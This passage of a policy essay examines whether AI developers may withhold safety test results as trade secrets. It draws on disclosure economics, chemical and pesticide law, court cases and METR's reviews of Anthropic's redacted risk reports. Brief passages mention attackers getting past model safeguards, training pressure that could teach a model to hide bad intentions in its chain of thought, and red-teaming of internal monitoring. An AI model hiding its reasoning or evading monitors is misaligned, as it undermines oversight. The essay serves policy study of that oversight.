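In this example the threshold is twice the cost, so companies facing a cost of 30 withhold everything below 60, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. More generally, Richarson's summary of Verrecchia's work in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) says that the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. Zhu adds, in slides on the 1983 model, that the cost may shrink over time, which could explain why companies report some bad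 news late. A secret test loses its value once competitors have built their own, so on this reasoning any exemption for it should expire.

### What happens when nobody checks the cost

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure has a real cost, and copying would hurt a company with a result of 90 as much as one with a result of 30. But only the company with the 30 withholds its result, so readers get a one-sided record even though no company has lied about its reasons.

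A secrecy claim can be checked against what the developer is willing to publish. A developer that publishes a failure rate of one in ten thousand can't easily argue that publishing a rate of one in twenty would reveal its methods. Both figures come from the same type of test and would help a competitor about equally, but customers would react to them differently.

Suppose the law requires publication but exempts any result that would cost the company at least 20 to publish, and nobody checks the claim. Every company can claim a cost of 20, so publication is voluntary again. If buyers knew that all the claims were false, unravelling would still lead companies to publish nearly every result, but false claims work because some companies do have secrets worth protecting.

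Suppose half the companies would lose 20 by publishing, the other half would lose nothing, and buyers can't tell which are which. Let s be the value buyers place on a company that doesn't publish. Companies that would lose nothing withhold results below s, and those that would lose 20 withhold results below s + 20. Since s must equal the average value of all withheld results, it is the square root of 200, or about 14.

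Companies with no secrets to protect can now hide every result below 14. This hurts companies with genuine secrets, because buyers valued a silent company at 20 when they could trust all secrecy claims and now value it at only 14. A developer with valuable methods would therefore benefit from having someone check its competitors' secrecy claims, which makes the industry's hostility to outside auditors a little surprising.

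All this assumes that buyers notice when a developer withholds results. The hospital group may read a vague summary and not know that the developer ran the test.

### Choosing not to know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), by the law professors A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, models a company that doesn't at first know how much harm its product will cause and has to pay for a test to find out. The cost of testing differs between companies. Buyers know the general range of possible harms, but they can't see whether a particular company has tested. A company that tests can prove its result to them. The buyers bear the harm, and in the basic version of the model the company doesn't have to compensate them.

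If publication is voluntary, companies can publish good results and hide bad ones. Silence looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove a bad result, because some silent companies don't know theirs. If publication is compulsory, a company that tests risks having to publish a bad result. Testing can still be profitable on average, because a company that knows its product's risk can set a better price, but it is less profitable than it would be if the company could hide bad results.

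Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. A product causes harm of either 0 or 8 per unit, with equal probability. The company's profit is (10 − h)²/4, where h is the harm that buyers expect. (This formula follows from straight-line demand and no production costs.)

| | Profit if the company tests | Profit if it doesn't | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish | 25 or 1, average 13 | 9 | 4 |
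| May stay silent | 25 or 4, average 14.5 | 4 | 10.5 |

The silent company's profit is 4 if two-thirds of companies can test their products at a cost of 10.5 or less, and do so. Half of those companies find that their product is harmful and keep quiet. The silent group then has equal numbers of products found to be harmful and products that were never tested, so buyers expect a harm of 6.

A company whose test costs 7 will run it if it can keep the result secret, but not if it has to publish. The option of secrecy makes testing more valuable because the company can hide a bad result. It also gives the company more reason to look for a good one, since buyers suspect every company that says nothing when silence is allowed.

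The lost test may have been worth running. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when demand is linear, a company that must publish its results gains only half as much from the information as society does. In this example, the company would gain 4 from a test that costs 7, while society would gain 8. But letting companies withhold results can lead to too much testing, because a company would then pay up to 10.5 for information worth 8 to society.

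Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary publication can be better for society. Compulsory publication gives buyers better information about the tests that companies run, while voluntary publication leads companies to run more tests. They couldn't find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. Their model therefore shows that a publication duty could backfire, but not that it usually does.

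### How well the argument fits AI

This argument, unlike those about copying, directly supports withholding a finding because it is bad. Separating the finding from the method doesn't answer this argument, so it is the most serious of the four.

The argument favours the rule that the three trade associations wanted, under which a developer could leave a result out without telling anyone, but it doesn't support California's redaction clause. In the model, silence protects a company because buyers can't tell whether it has tested. A marked redaction reveals that it has. If only companies with bad results redacted, buyers in the example would expect a harm of 8, and the company's profit would be 1, the same as if it had published. Companies that redact for honest reasons would provide some cover, but much less than complete silence would.

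The model also leaves out some of the main reasons for testing AI, since its companies use their results only to set prices and persuade buyers. Real developers also test their filters to fix them, and a company that fears a lawsuit or a disaster will want to know about a failure even if it has to publish it. Because of these motives, a duty to publish discourages testing less than the model implies. A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that the same motives make each deterred test a greater loss, as the company can't fix the failures that the test would have revealed.

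More importantly, the people harmed in the model are customers, but if somebody uses an AI system to make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. The model also leaves out the value of bad news to governments, hospitals and other developers, who could use it to prepare. In the model, the extra tests that secrecy encourages help the public only when the results are good, because companies hide the bad results, which matter most for catastrophic risks.

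Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Buyers don't need to know the risk if they can count on full compensation, and the price includes the expected payments. Strict liability won't solve the problem for a pandemic, because no developer could pay for the damage.

### What a duty to test changes

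If the law requires companies to test, they can no longer avoid having to publish results by choosing not to test. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly regulate what companies find out, it should also make them publish it. In the example, a company that has to pay 7 for the test anyway can't avoid learning bad news by skipping it.

Defenders of commercial secrecy doubt that regulators know enough to choose the right tests. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A company can pass the required test without checking for a more worrying risk.

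AI developers would have even more room to do that. A fixed test may be out of date within months, and a developer can run it without trying hard to draw out what the model can do. A useful duty would have to cover the effort as well as the test, for example by setting a minimum amount of expert time, and somebody would have to update it often.

California and the European Union have each adopted half of this solution. California makes large developers publish test results but lets them choose the tests, while the EU requires testing but tells the public little about the results. The concern that publication discourages testing is therefore strongest in California, where a developer that fears publication can lawfully plan fewer or easier tests. Tightening California's redaction clause without changing anything else would give developers another reason to do so.

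## The case for excluding safety findings from commercial secrecy

Legislators have already applied versions of the exclusionary view to chemicals, pesticides and pollution. On this view, commercial harm never justifies withholding a safety finding. Several of their rules make the test methods public as well as the results.

### Why the company's loss doesn't justify secrecy

Trade secrecy rewards a company for a useful discovery by stopping competitors from copying it. But publishing the imaginary developer's one-in-twenty failure rate would harm the company mainly because customers would act on the truth.

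That alone can't justify compulsory publication, since companies lawfully keep many embarrassing truths to themselves. The developer doesn't have to tell the hospital group that its best engineers have resigned, for example. But a safety finding is about danger to other people, most of whom never agreed to take the risk. The hospital group can ask questions before it signs, but the victims of a pathogen wouldn't know there was anything to ask about.

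Lawmakers already reason this way about drugs. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in Europe, Congress required drug companies to disclose side effects, as Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) recount in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* A manufacturer must warn patients that a pill can damage the liver, even if the warning leads them to switch to a competitor's pill. The international sustainability reporting standard similarly lets companies withhold commercially sensitive information about opportunities but not about risks.

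A defender of secrecy could answer that patients can switch pills, whereas the public can do very little about a pathogen, so the developer could tell a regulator in confidence and let it act for everyone. This is a good argument for telling the regulator, but it assumes that the regulator will read the evidence correctly. If it doesn't, outsiders can't correct the mistake without seeing the same evidence.

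### American rules for chemicals and pesticides

Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which governs industrial chemicals in the United States, generally bars the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from disclosing confidential business information that companies submit (15 U.S.C. § 2613). Section 14(b) removes this protection from health and safety studies. If somebody requests such a study under FOIA, the EPA can't refuse by citing Exemption 4, which kept most of the lens makers' data private.

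The rule covers any chemical on sale and any chemical for which the Act requires testing or advance notice to the agency. The public can therefore sometimes see a study before the chemical goes on sale. California's transparency reports, by contrast, describe only released models.

Section 14(b) doesn't authorise the agency to disclose information that reveals how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of the chemicals in a mixture. Formulas and molecular structures stay protected if they would reveal either. Congress therefore distinguished what a chemical does from how a company makes it. The methods of a toxicity test can normally be disclosed, because the exclusion from secrecy covers the whole study.

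This still leaves the chemical's name open to dispute, and industry lawyers have argued that Congress meant to protect confidential chemical identities even in studies the public can read. But a study that finds tumours in rats is little help to a factory worker who can't tell whether he handles the chemical. The problem is smaller for AI because a system card includes the model's name, though the report should also identify the version the testers used.

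The pesticide statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), is more explicit about methods. Under section 10(d), in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, the public may see all information about the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide. Congress added this provision in 1978. It made exceptions for three kinds of information:

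- manufacturing and quality-control processes
- the details of methods for detecting or measuring deliberately added inert ingredients, which are those that don't attack the pest
- the identity and percentage of those ingredients

FIFRA thus allows disclosure of nearly all test methods and protects mainly the recipe. The EPA may disclose even the recipe if it determines that this is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and the company can ask a court to stop the disclosure. TSCA has a similar override, under which the agency cannot consider the cost of disclosure.

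Once the tests were published, a competitor could use them to get approval for its own version of the pesticide. Congress therefore restricted how competitors could use the data. A separate section of FIFRA governs the use of published data in applications for registration. The EPA may not knowingly give the data to companies that sell pesticides abroad, and anyone who wants to inspect it must affirm that they aren't collecting it for such a company. Some companies still objected, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that disclosing data submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy could be a taking.

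An AI law could copy this approach by publishing test methods and making competitors pay to use them, but enforcement would be much harder. A pesticide company needs the EPA's approval before it can sell anything, so the agency can see whose data the company relies on. An AI developer can read a competitor's test method and run the same test in private.

### Emissions into the environment

Under European environmental law, public authorities can't refuse a request for information on emissions into the environment on the ground of commercial confidentiality. For other environmental information, they can normally refuse on that ground after weighing the company's interest against the public's. The emissions rule comes from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information, and a 2003 EU directive puts it into effect.

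Pesticide companies wanted a narrow definition of emissions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the question in *Bayer CropScience SA-NV, Stichting De Bijenstichting v College* (2016). A Dutch bee-protection association had asked for 84 documents about products containing the insecticide imidacloprid. The Dutch regulator decided to release 35 of them, including laboratory studies of the insecticide's effects on bees and measurements of residues in pollen and honey, but Bayer objected.

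The court held that "emissions" includes the release of pesticides, because releasing them into the environment is part of their normal function. It rejected the argument by Bayer, the German government and the European Commission that the term meant releases from industrial installations such as factories. It also held that the exclusion covers the effects of emissions, whether scientists studied them in a field or a laboratory, because the public has an interest in understanding how emissions could harm the environment.

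The court limited the exclusion to emissions foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. A study of realistic worst-case conditions is covered, but a test using far more than the authorised dose isn't. If a document also contains confidential information, the authority has to release only the relevant data that it can separate from the rest. Because the exclusion depends on what a study was about, it doesn't automatically keep methods secret or require the whole file to be released. Partly for this reason, the court rejected the argument that the exclusion violated companies' property rights.

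An AI developer could try to use the ruling on excessive doses to withhold its pre-mitigation results. Customers never use the model with its safeguards off, so the developer might say that such a test is like giving bees a massive overdose. The comparison is weak because attackers try to get past safeguards, and the developer's own testers succeeded one time in twenty. The pre-mitigation result describes what could happen after a foreseeable failure. A test in which specialists spend months retraining a stolen model might be closer to the overdose. Legislators who borrow the European wording should say whether it covers pre-mitigation tests, or developers will litigate the question.

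### The glyphosate studies

A later case concerned whether outsiders could check a published result. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published its conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. EFSA said it had relied partly on studies the cancer agency hadn't assessed, many of them unpublished.

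In the case behind the EU General Court's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for unpublished studies. EFSA released the raw data and findings from 75 studies, but withheld the parts that described materials, experimental conditions and methods, and the parts that discussed the results. It said that outsiders could scrutinise its conclusion using the released data and the documents already published, and that releasing the rest could seriously harm companies that had paid for the studies.

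EFSA had separated findings from methods, much as a moderate supporter of exclusion might propose for AI. The members of parliament sued over the 12 studies they considered most important, and won. According to FoodNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019), the court held that the studies related to emissions, so EU law deemed their disclosure to be in the overriding public interest. EFSA could not withhold the methods to protect the companies' commercial interests.

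The court's reasoning depended on the emissions rule, so it doesn't create a general right to see test methods. But the dispute is a good argument against letting companies disclose findings only to a regulator, in confidence. Two public bodies had disagreed about whether the same chemical was likely to cause cancer, and outsiders who wanted to know which was right needed to see how the companies had run the experiments. The CJEU's *When a person requests access to environmental documents* (2016), a press release on *Bayer CropScience* and a companion case, says the exclusion covers information that lets the public check whether an authority assessed emissions correctly.

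The EU's AI rules leave outsiders in roughly the position those members of parliament were in before they sued. If the AI Office decides a model is safe and an independent laboratory disagrees, nobody outside the office can check its evidence.

### Clinical trial reports

Medicines are a weaker precedent. EU law does not categorically exclude clinical trial results from commercial secrecy, so the European Medicines Agency (EMA) applies the ordinary exception for commercial interests. PTC Therapeutics had given the agency a clinical study report to support its application to sell Translarna, a drug for a very rare disease. When a competitor asked for the report, the agency redacted some passages and decided to release the rest.

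PTC claimed that the law should presume the whole report confidential. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, agreed (Kelly and Ewert, 2019, *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*). The court did not follow his advice. According to the CJEU's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), an agency may apply a general presumption of confidentiality to some types of document, but it can instead examine each document individually, as the EMA had done.

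The court also said that a company that wants to keep a passage secret must identify it before the agency makes its decision, and explain specifically how disclosure would harm its commercial interests. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data isn't enough. PTC had done neither, so the agency could release the report. The passages the agency had already redacted stayed secret, and PTC could have argued for more redactions if it had been specific.

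The test was whether a company had explained its claim to confidentiality, and both results and methods could pass or fail it. PTC lost because it didn't make its case properly, so another company might still be able to protect a trial result. cep's *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* criticises the court for recognising the risk of misuse without acting on it.

Even so, the imaginary developer would struggle to meet this test, because it would have to explain how a competitor could use the one-in-twenty figure. The risk of losing a sale to the hospital group doesn't explain that.

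### State statutes and the RISE Act

Some American states exclude safety information from trade secrecy in narrower fields. Hattingh cites California's Public Resources Code, which exempts certain "health and safety data" from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks, which can require disclosure of information about public health, safety or the environment even if it is a trade secret. Neither rule deals with AI. But California's legislature clearly knew how to write such an exclusion, and it did not include one when it let AI developers redact trade secrets.

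A federal bill would apply a similar idea to AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date:

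- a model card, which describes matters such as evaluation methods, performance, limitations and risk mitigations
- a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including its system prompt

Under the bill, a developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill would allow no redactions from the model card, where the test results would normally appear. A developer that wanted to keep its secrets could instead give up the immunity.

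In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis says developers must disclose their specifications so that professionals can make informed decisions about which AI tools to use. If the hospital group read a bad result and chose another developer, her bill would be working as she intended.

But the bill might not require the imaginary developer to publish its failure rate. The bill is mainly about errors, such as false or incomplete answers, and a model that gives an attacker correct instructions for making a pathogen hasn't made that kind of error. The model card has to match industry standards and the rigour of the developer's competitors, so a developer might leave out the rate if others did the same.

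The safety limit on redactions is also too broad in one respect. Hidden instructions that tell a model how to recognise a dangerous request are related to safety, so the developer couldn't redact them as trade secrets. The bill has no security exception, so a developer might have to choose between immunity and keeping these instructions from attackers.

PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* listed the bill as still before the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

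### Results that can't be separated from the method

Critics of exclusion can point to findings that mean little without the method, as with Hattingh's test. Readers could not judge the result if the law required only its disclosure, but disclosing the method too would let others easily copy the test.

FIFRA accepts the second outcome because a competitor who copies a toxicity test hasn't copied the pesticide. This reasoning mostly applies to AI, since developers make their money from models, not tests. But an AI test, unlike a toxicity test, can also help build the product. If it contains a thousand tasks and a program that scores the answers, a competitor may be able to train its own model on them.

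A sensible compromise would require developers to publish details of the testing with every finding, such as the testers' expertise, the hours they spent, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. Developers could keep the tasks and the scoring program secret. Readers could then judge how thorough the testing was, and a competitor would still have to build its own test. This would give readers less than the members of parliament won in the glyphosate case, but far more than a percentage alone.

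A few findings would still reveal something valuable, most obviously that a model has an unexpected capability. The chemical laws suggest that the developer should publish what the model can do but withhold how it was trained to do it. Supporters of exclusion have to accept that this would alert competitors to the capability. That is easier to accept if the capability is dangerous, because other developers may need to check their own models for it.

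### Findings that help attackers

Security remains a separate ground for withholding, so a developer that can't call its failure rate a trade secret may instead say that publishing the rate would endanger the public.

An AI developer could switch to a security claim more easily than a pesticide company could. A study showing that a pesticide harms bees mainly gives people reason to be careful, whereas attackers can always learn something from a report on a model's safeguards. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to state what an attacker could do with each passage they withhold, and to publish the passage once they have fixed the weakness. They could also require developers to publish an overall failure rate in every case, while allowing them to withhold the breakdown by type of attack. These rules would make false security claims harder to write, but someone would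 still have to review the claims.

### Tests without standards

Chemical and drug companies usually follow established protocols in their safety tests. Publishing the protocol gives a competitor little, because the expensive part is running the experiment. AI developers often design their own tests, so publishing a method can reveal much more of their work.

The lack of standards also makes the method more important to readers. When a chemical company uses a standard test, readers who know the test can often interpret its result from a table. They have no such reference point for a test that an AI developer invented, which strengthens both the public's reason to ask for the method and the developer's reason to keep it secret.

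A more serious difference is that regulators require many of the tests on pesticides and medicines. A pesticide company can't avoid an embarrassing study by deciding not to run it, because it needs the results to get its product approved. California lets AI developers choose their own tests, so it would need to require testing as well as adopt the exclusion. Otherwise, developers might test less, as the companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model do. The European Union could adopt the exclusion with less risk, because it already requires testing.

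The American chemical laws also depend on an agency having the complete study. If a company claims that a toxicity result would reveal its manufacturing process, an EPA official can read the result and disagree. Even so, chemical companies have claimed too much secrecy. If California only added a sentence to SB 53 saying that safety findings are never trade secrets, the imaginary developer could still delete its failure rate by calling it a detail of how its filters work, and no official would routinely see what it had deleted.

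## The case for withholding only under outside review

Excluding safety findings from trade secrecy achieves little if the developer alone decides which passages count as findings. Hattingh would let developers keep most of their trade secrets, but he would have the state check their secrecy claims and overrule them when the public needs the information.

### Faults in the redaction clauses

In September 2025, Hattingh argued that a developer could obey any of the bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan and still leave the public uninformed, because a genuine trade secret can also be what readers most need to know. Legislators can't solve this by listing the important details in advance. A short description of the testing may be enough to judge one model, while judging another may take access to databases or to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which are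 among a developer's most valuable secrets.

The bills also did little about doubtful secrecy claims. They made developers justify their redactions but didn't say what counts as a sufficient justification.

Hattingh's remaining worry is that the first AI statutes could make it harder for later legislatures to require disclosure. A company can sometimes challenge a law that makes it publish a trade secret, and its chances depend partly on whether it could reasonably have expected secrecy. If the first statutes let developers redact every trade secret, however grave the danger it concerns, developers will come to expect secrecy. Hattingh cites a 2002 ruling in which a federal appeals court stopped a state from publishing cigarette ingredients. Nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but American law had traditionally allowed it.

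This is a good reason to write limits into the first statutes instead of waiting for a scandal. Doing so may be less urgent than he suggests, because legislators have been rewriting these laws almost every year, so a developer would have some trouble persuading a court that it had relied on them not changing.

### A public-interest override and a way to enforce it

Hattingh wants to add a public-interest override to the trade-secret exemption. Developers could not cite trade secrecy to redact information if publishing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks", or about how they assess and manage those risks. Less important secrets would stay protected. The statute could also settle some cases in advance, for example by always protecting model weights as secrets.

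He would then give the attorney general a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and its reasons for them.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer gets a hearing and may suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer releases the corrected document.

The imaginary developer would have to tell the attorney general why a failure rate of one in twenty is a trade secret. It would probably lose, because readers can't judge the risk without the number. At the hearing it might offer to publish a range, such as between one in ten and one in fifty, which would give the hospital group most of what it needs. The hearing would be more useful to a developer with a clever new test. That developer could offer to describe the testers' expertise and publish the hours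 they spent, while keeping the idea behind the test secret.

Companies in other industries already face such checks. Hattingh notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules require companies to defend their secrecy claims if the government challenges them. The chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge. His four steps omit that right but should include it, because a hospital group has more reason than a busy attorney general to care about one missing number.

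He considers the override the more important of his two changes, because developers would know from the start not to expect complete secrecy. But he admits the override may change few redactions if nobody can contest them.

A larger gap in the proposal is that developers could avoid review by describing their results vaguely. They would have considerable freedom over what to include and how to frame it, which Hattingh presents as a reason the burden on them would be small. A developer that writes "effective against the great majority of attempts" has redacted nothing, so it has nothing to send to the attorney general. To catch this, the law would have to require developers to file their full results alongside the published summary.

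### What the enacted laws changed

Most of these criticisms still apply. The laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted contain no public-interest override, no standard for judging whether a justification is sufficient, and no procedure for contesting a redaction.

When Hattingh wrote, California's bill was the only one of the four that didn't let the attorney general request the unredacted document. New York has since dropped that right, so now neither state provides it. The difference between summaries and results also matters more now, because the bills he studied asked for specific details of tests and the enacted laws ask for summaries.

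Illinois did more with its annual audit. Hattingh doubted that private auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade-secret claims when redactions are a small part of their job. His doubt still applies, but the auditor can at least compare the full results with the summary, which the attorney general could not do under his procedure.

### Showing different readers different amounts

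A law can require graded disclosure instead of either publishing a document in full or hiding it. The public sees some of the evidence, vetted researchers see more, and the government may see everything. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, which could apply to the imaginary developer as follows.

| Level | What the researcher releases | Possible use in the imaginary case |
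|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, testing software and overall results | The failure rate of one in twenty |
| Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks | The number of attempts and the testers' expertise, without their prompts |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who repeat or attack the tests | The successful prompts and the filter settings |
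| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay, with the material to follow | An attack that the developer hasn't yet learned to stop |

Navaie compares this to medicine, where companies keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on adverse reactions. The ladder has no separate level for government. The European Union has something like a government level, since the AI Office receives full reports, but it has no level for vetted researchers.

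Each restriction would be decided by a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. When a developer uses the research to justify releasing a model, the decision would instead go to a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments. The committee would have to record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious misuse would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level of restriction applies, and when to reconsider. Its members would sign a public log of the categories of material withheld. Anyone could challenge a decision before a second committee, and at least half of that committee's members would have to be new.

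The log would be better than complete secrecy, because readers would know who approved the restriction and when it comes up for review. Navaie also wants researchers to report failures along with successes, so a developer that followed the code could not leave out the one-in-twenty result.

But the procedure was built for dangerous information and doesn't work well for commercial secrets. The ladder is supposed to protect both, yet every question on the committee's form concerns misuse. A developer that wants to hide a cheap testing method from competitors has no attacker to describe, and under the rules an incomplete form is a reason to refuse. The form needs a matching question about what a competitor could copy. Oddly, the lead researcher also helps decide whether to restrict their own work.

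### Filing in confidence

Developers could instead give their full results to a government agency that promises to keep them confidential. The agency could then demand better safeguards. But if the agency is federal, the public may never see the results, because of how the Supreme Court now interprets FOIA's Exemption 4.

In 2019, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* dropped the test of substantial competitive harm. The case began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The department lost at trial under the old test and chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade group appealed instead and won in the Supreme Court. It is now enough for a company to show that it customarily keeps the information private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy. The court didn't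 decide whether the assurance is essential.

The imaginary developer could easily meet this standard by redacting the failure rate from its public report, which would show that it keeps the number private, and filing the full version with an agency that has promised confidentiality. A 2016 amendment to FOIA still requires the agency to foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. Courts disagree about whether the loss of privacy is enough harm or the company must face commercial damage.

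Exemption 4 has no public-interest override. In a 1999 D.C. Circuit case, a consumer group sought records about drugs that companies had abandoned over safety problems. The group argued that publishing the records would stop other companies from repeating dangerous mistakes, but the court refused to weigh that benefit. Officials also can't release a company's trade secrets at their own discretion, because a federal employee who reveals them without legal authority commits a crime.

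A federal law that relies on confidential filing should say when the agency may publish, as the chemical and pesticide statutes do. Otherwise a result will usually stay private if the developer wants it to.

### Who controls what outside testers publish

Many developers let outsiders test their models before release, usually under confidentiality agreements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, records who controls whether those tests are published. It uses evidence from company documents and a survey, up to early June 2026.

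| Company | What testers may publish about a model before its release | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their findings, after Anthropic reviews and possibly redacts them | Its own summary of the main findings |
| OpenAI | Their findings, with OpenAI's approval | Extracts or summaries, with the final say over the system card |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish recorded | Its own summary, with the final say over the text |
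| Meta | Not specified | Its own summary of at least some findings |

OpenAI's testers can publish without approval if they independently rerun their tests on the released model. That right is useful, but the public model has its safeguards on, so testers may be unable to reproduce results from before the safeguards were added. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including the British and American governments' testing institutes, themselves prefer to keep some of their full findings private.

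The Chinese developer Z.ai had the most permissive policy in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 evidence. It said evaluators could publish without its approval once a model was out. Z.ai commissioned no outside testing before releasing the model covered in the 2026 edition.

These testers mostly know only their own results, but judging a redaction requires seeing the company's results as well. The Future of Life Institute separately measures whether a developer hires outside experts to verify its own dangerous-capability tests, and it found no mention of this for any of the nine flagship models.

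### What a reviewer could certify

Anthropic has gone further with its separate risk reports. One of them covered the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company gave outsiders both the redacted and unredacted versions and asked them to comment publicly on the redactions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

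The reviewers looked at how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any redaction affected their disagreements with the report. They found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The redacted details included how the company filters data and trains its models, which competitors could plausibly use. The reviewers thought this potential harm from copying justified the redactions.

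One group of redactions did matter to the reviewers' conclusions. It included an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, which helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability. At METR's suggestion, the public version mentions that Anthropic shared such an estimate, but it omits the number. The reviewers agreed with withholding the number, although they could not verify it directly.

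The reviewers' questions also led to a correction that no reader of the public version could have prompted. Anthropic had first told them that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

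METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. That report had five redactions, four of which Anthropic labelled as protecting intellectual property. The reviewers found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though they agreed it was commercially sensitive. They accepted all five redactions, but thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

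California's redaction clause protects trade secrets but doesn't mention commercial sensitivity, so a reviewer who applies a general balancing test might approve a redaction that the statute forbids. To prevent this, a law that relies on reviewers has to specify which test they use.

The reviewers could say much less about omissions. Anthropic had privately told them things that don't appear in the report, and METR did not review whether each of them should have been included. A later case shows why omissions matter. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions that the company wanted comments on, yet it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests. In its original review of the section, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report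 was not enough to establish this.

Someone working inside the company would have a better chance of noticing omitted results. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. METR has already made short visits of this kind. According to its list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring (published in March), and it ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety organisation (published in October). Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Neither reviewed redactions, and an embedded evaluator who finds an omitted result still needs permission to publish it.

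The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review part of the August 2026 risk report, and published the review. The review objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A company's own product should not count as an outside reviewer, but the objection shows that a redaction can be properly marked and still remove too much.

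### Whether review can replace publication

METR's own work is evidence against an argument developers could make, that the public doesn't need to see everything once a competent reviewer has. The reviewers relied on what outsiders had and hadn't seen. They said they would have been less confident in their conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

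METR also changed some criticisms because of private information. For example, it had objected that Anthropic didn't explain why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, and it dropped the objection after the company told it the cause. METR is honest about this and marks where it happened, but readers can't tell whether the explanation would have satisfied anyone else.

Regulators have held evidence that outside experts interpreted differently. In August 2006, GlaxoSmithKline gave the US Food and Drug Administration a combined analysis of 42 trials of its diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia. Patients who took the drug had about 30 per cent more heart problems caused by poor blood supply. The agency was still studying the issue in May 2007, when the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published their own analysis, which found 43 per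 cent higher odds of a heart attack. They could do the analysis largely because GlaxoSmithKline had been posting trial results online since it settled a lawsuit by New York's attorney general over a different drug. The agency issued a safety alert the same day, and later that year it added its most serious warning to the label.

The outsiders may have been wrong about rosiglitazone. In 2013 the agency lifted most of its restrictions on the drug, after experts re-examined a large trial and found no more heart attacks than with standard diabetes drugs. A defender of confidential review could say that publication frightened patients away from a useful medicine, but it also alerted patients and doctors to a possible danger that the company and the agency had known about for nine months and most of them had not. Publication also let other experts debate the evidence, which eventually helped the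 drug's case.

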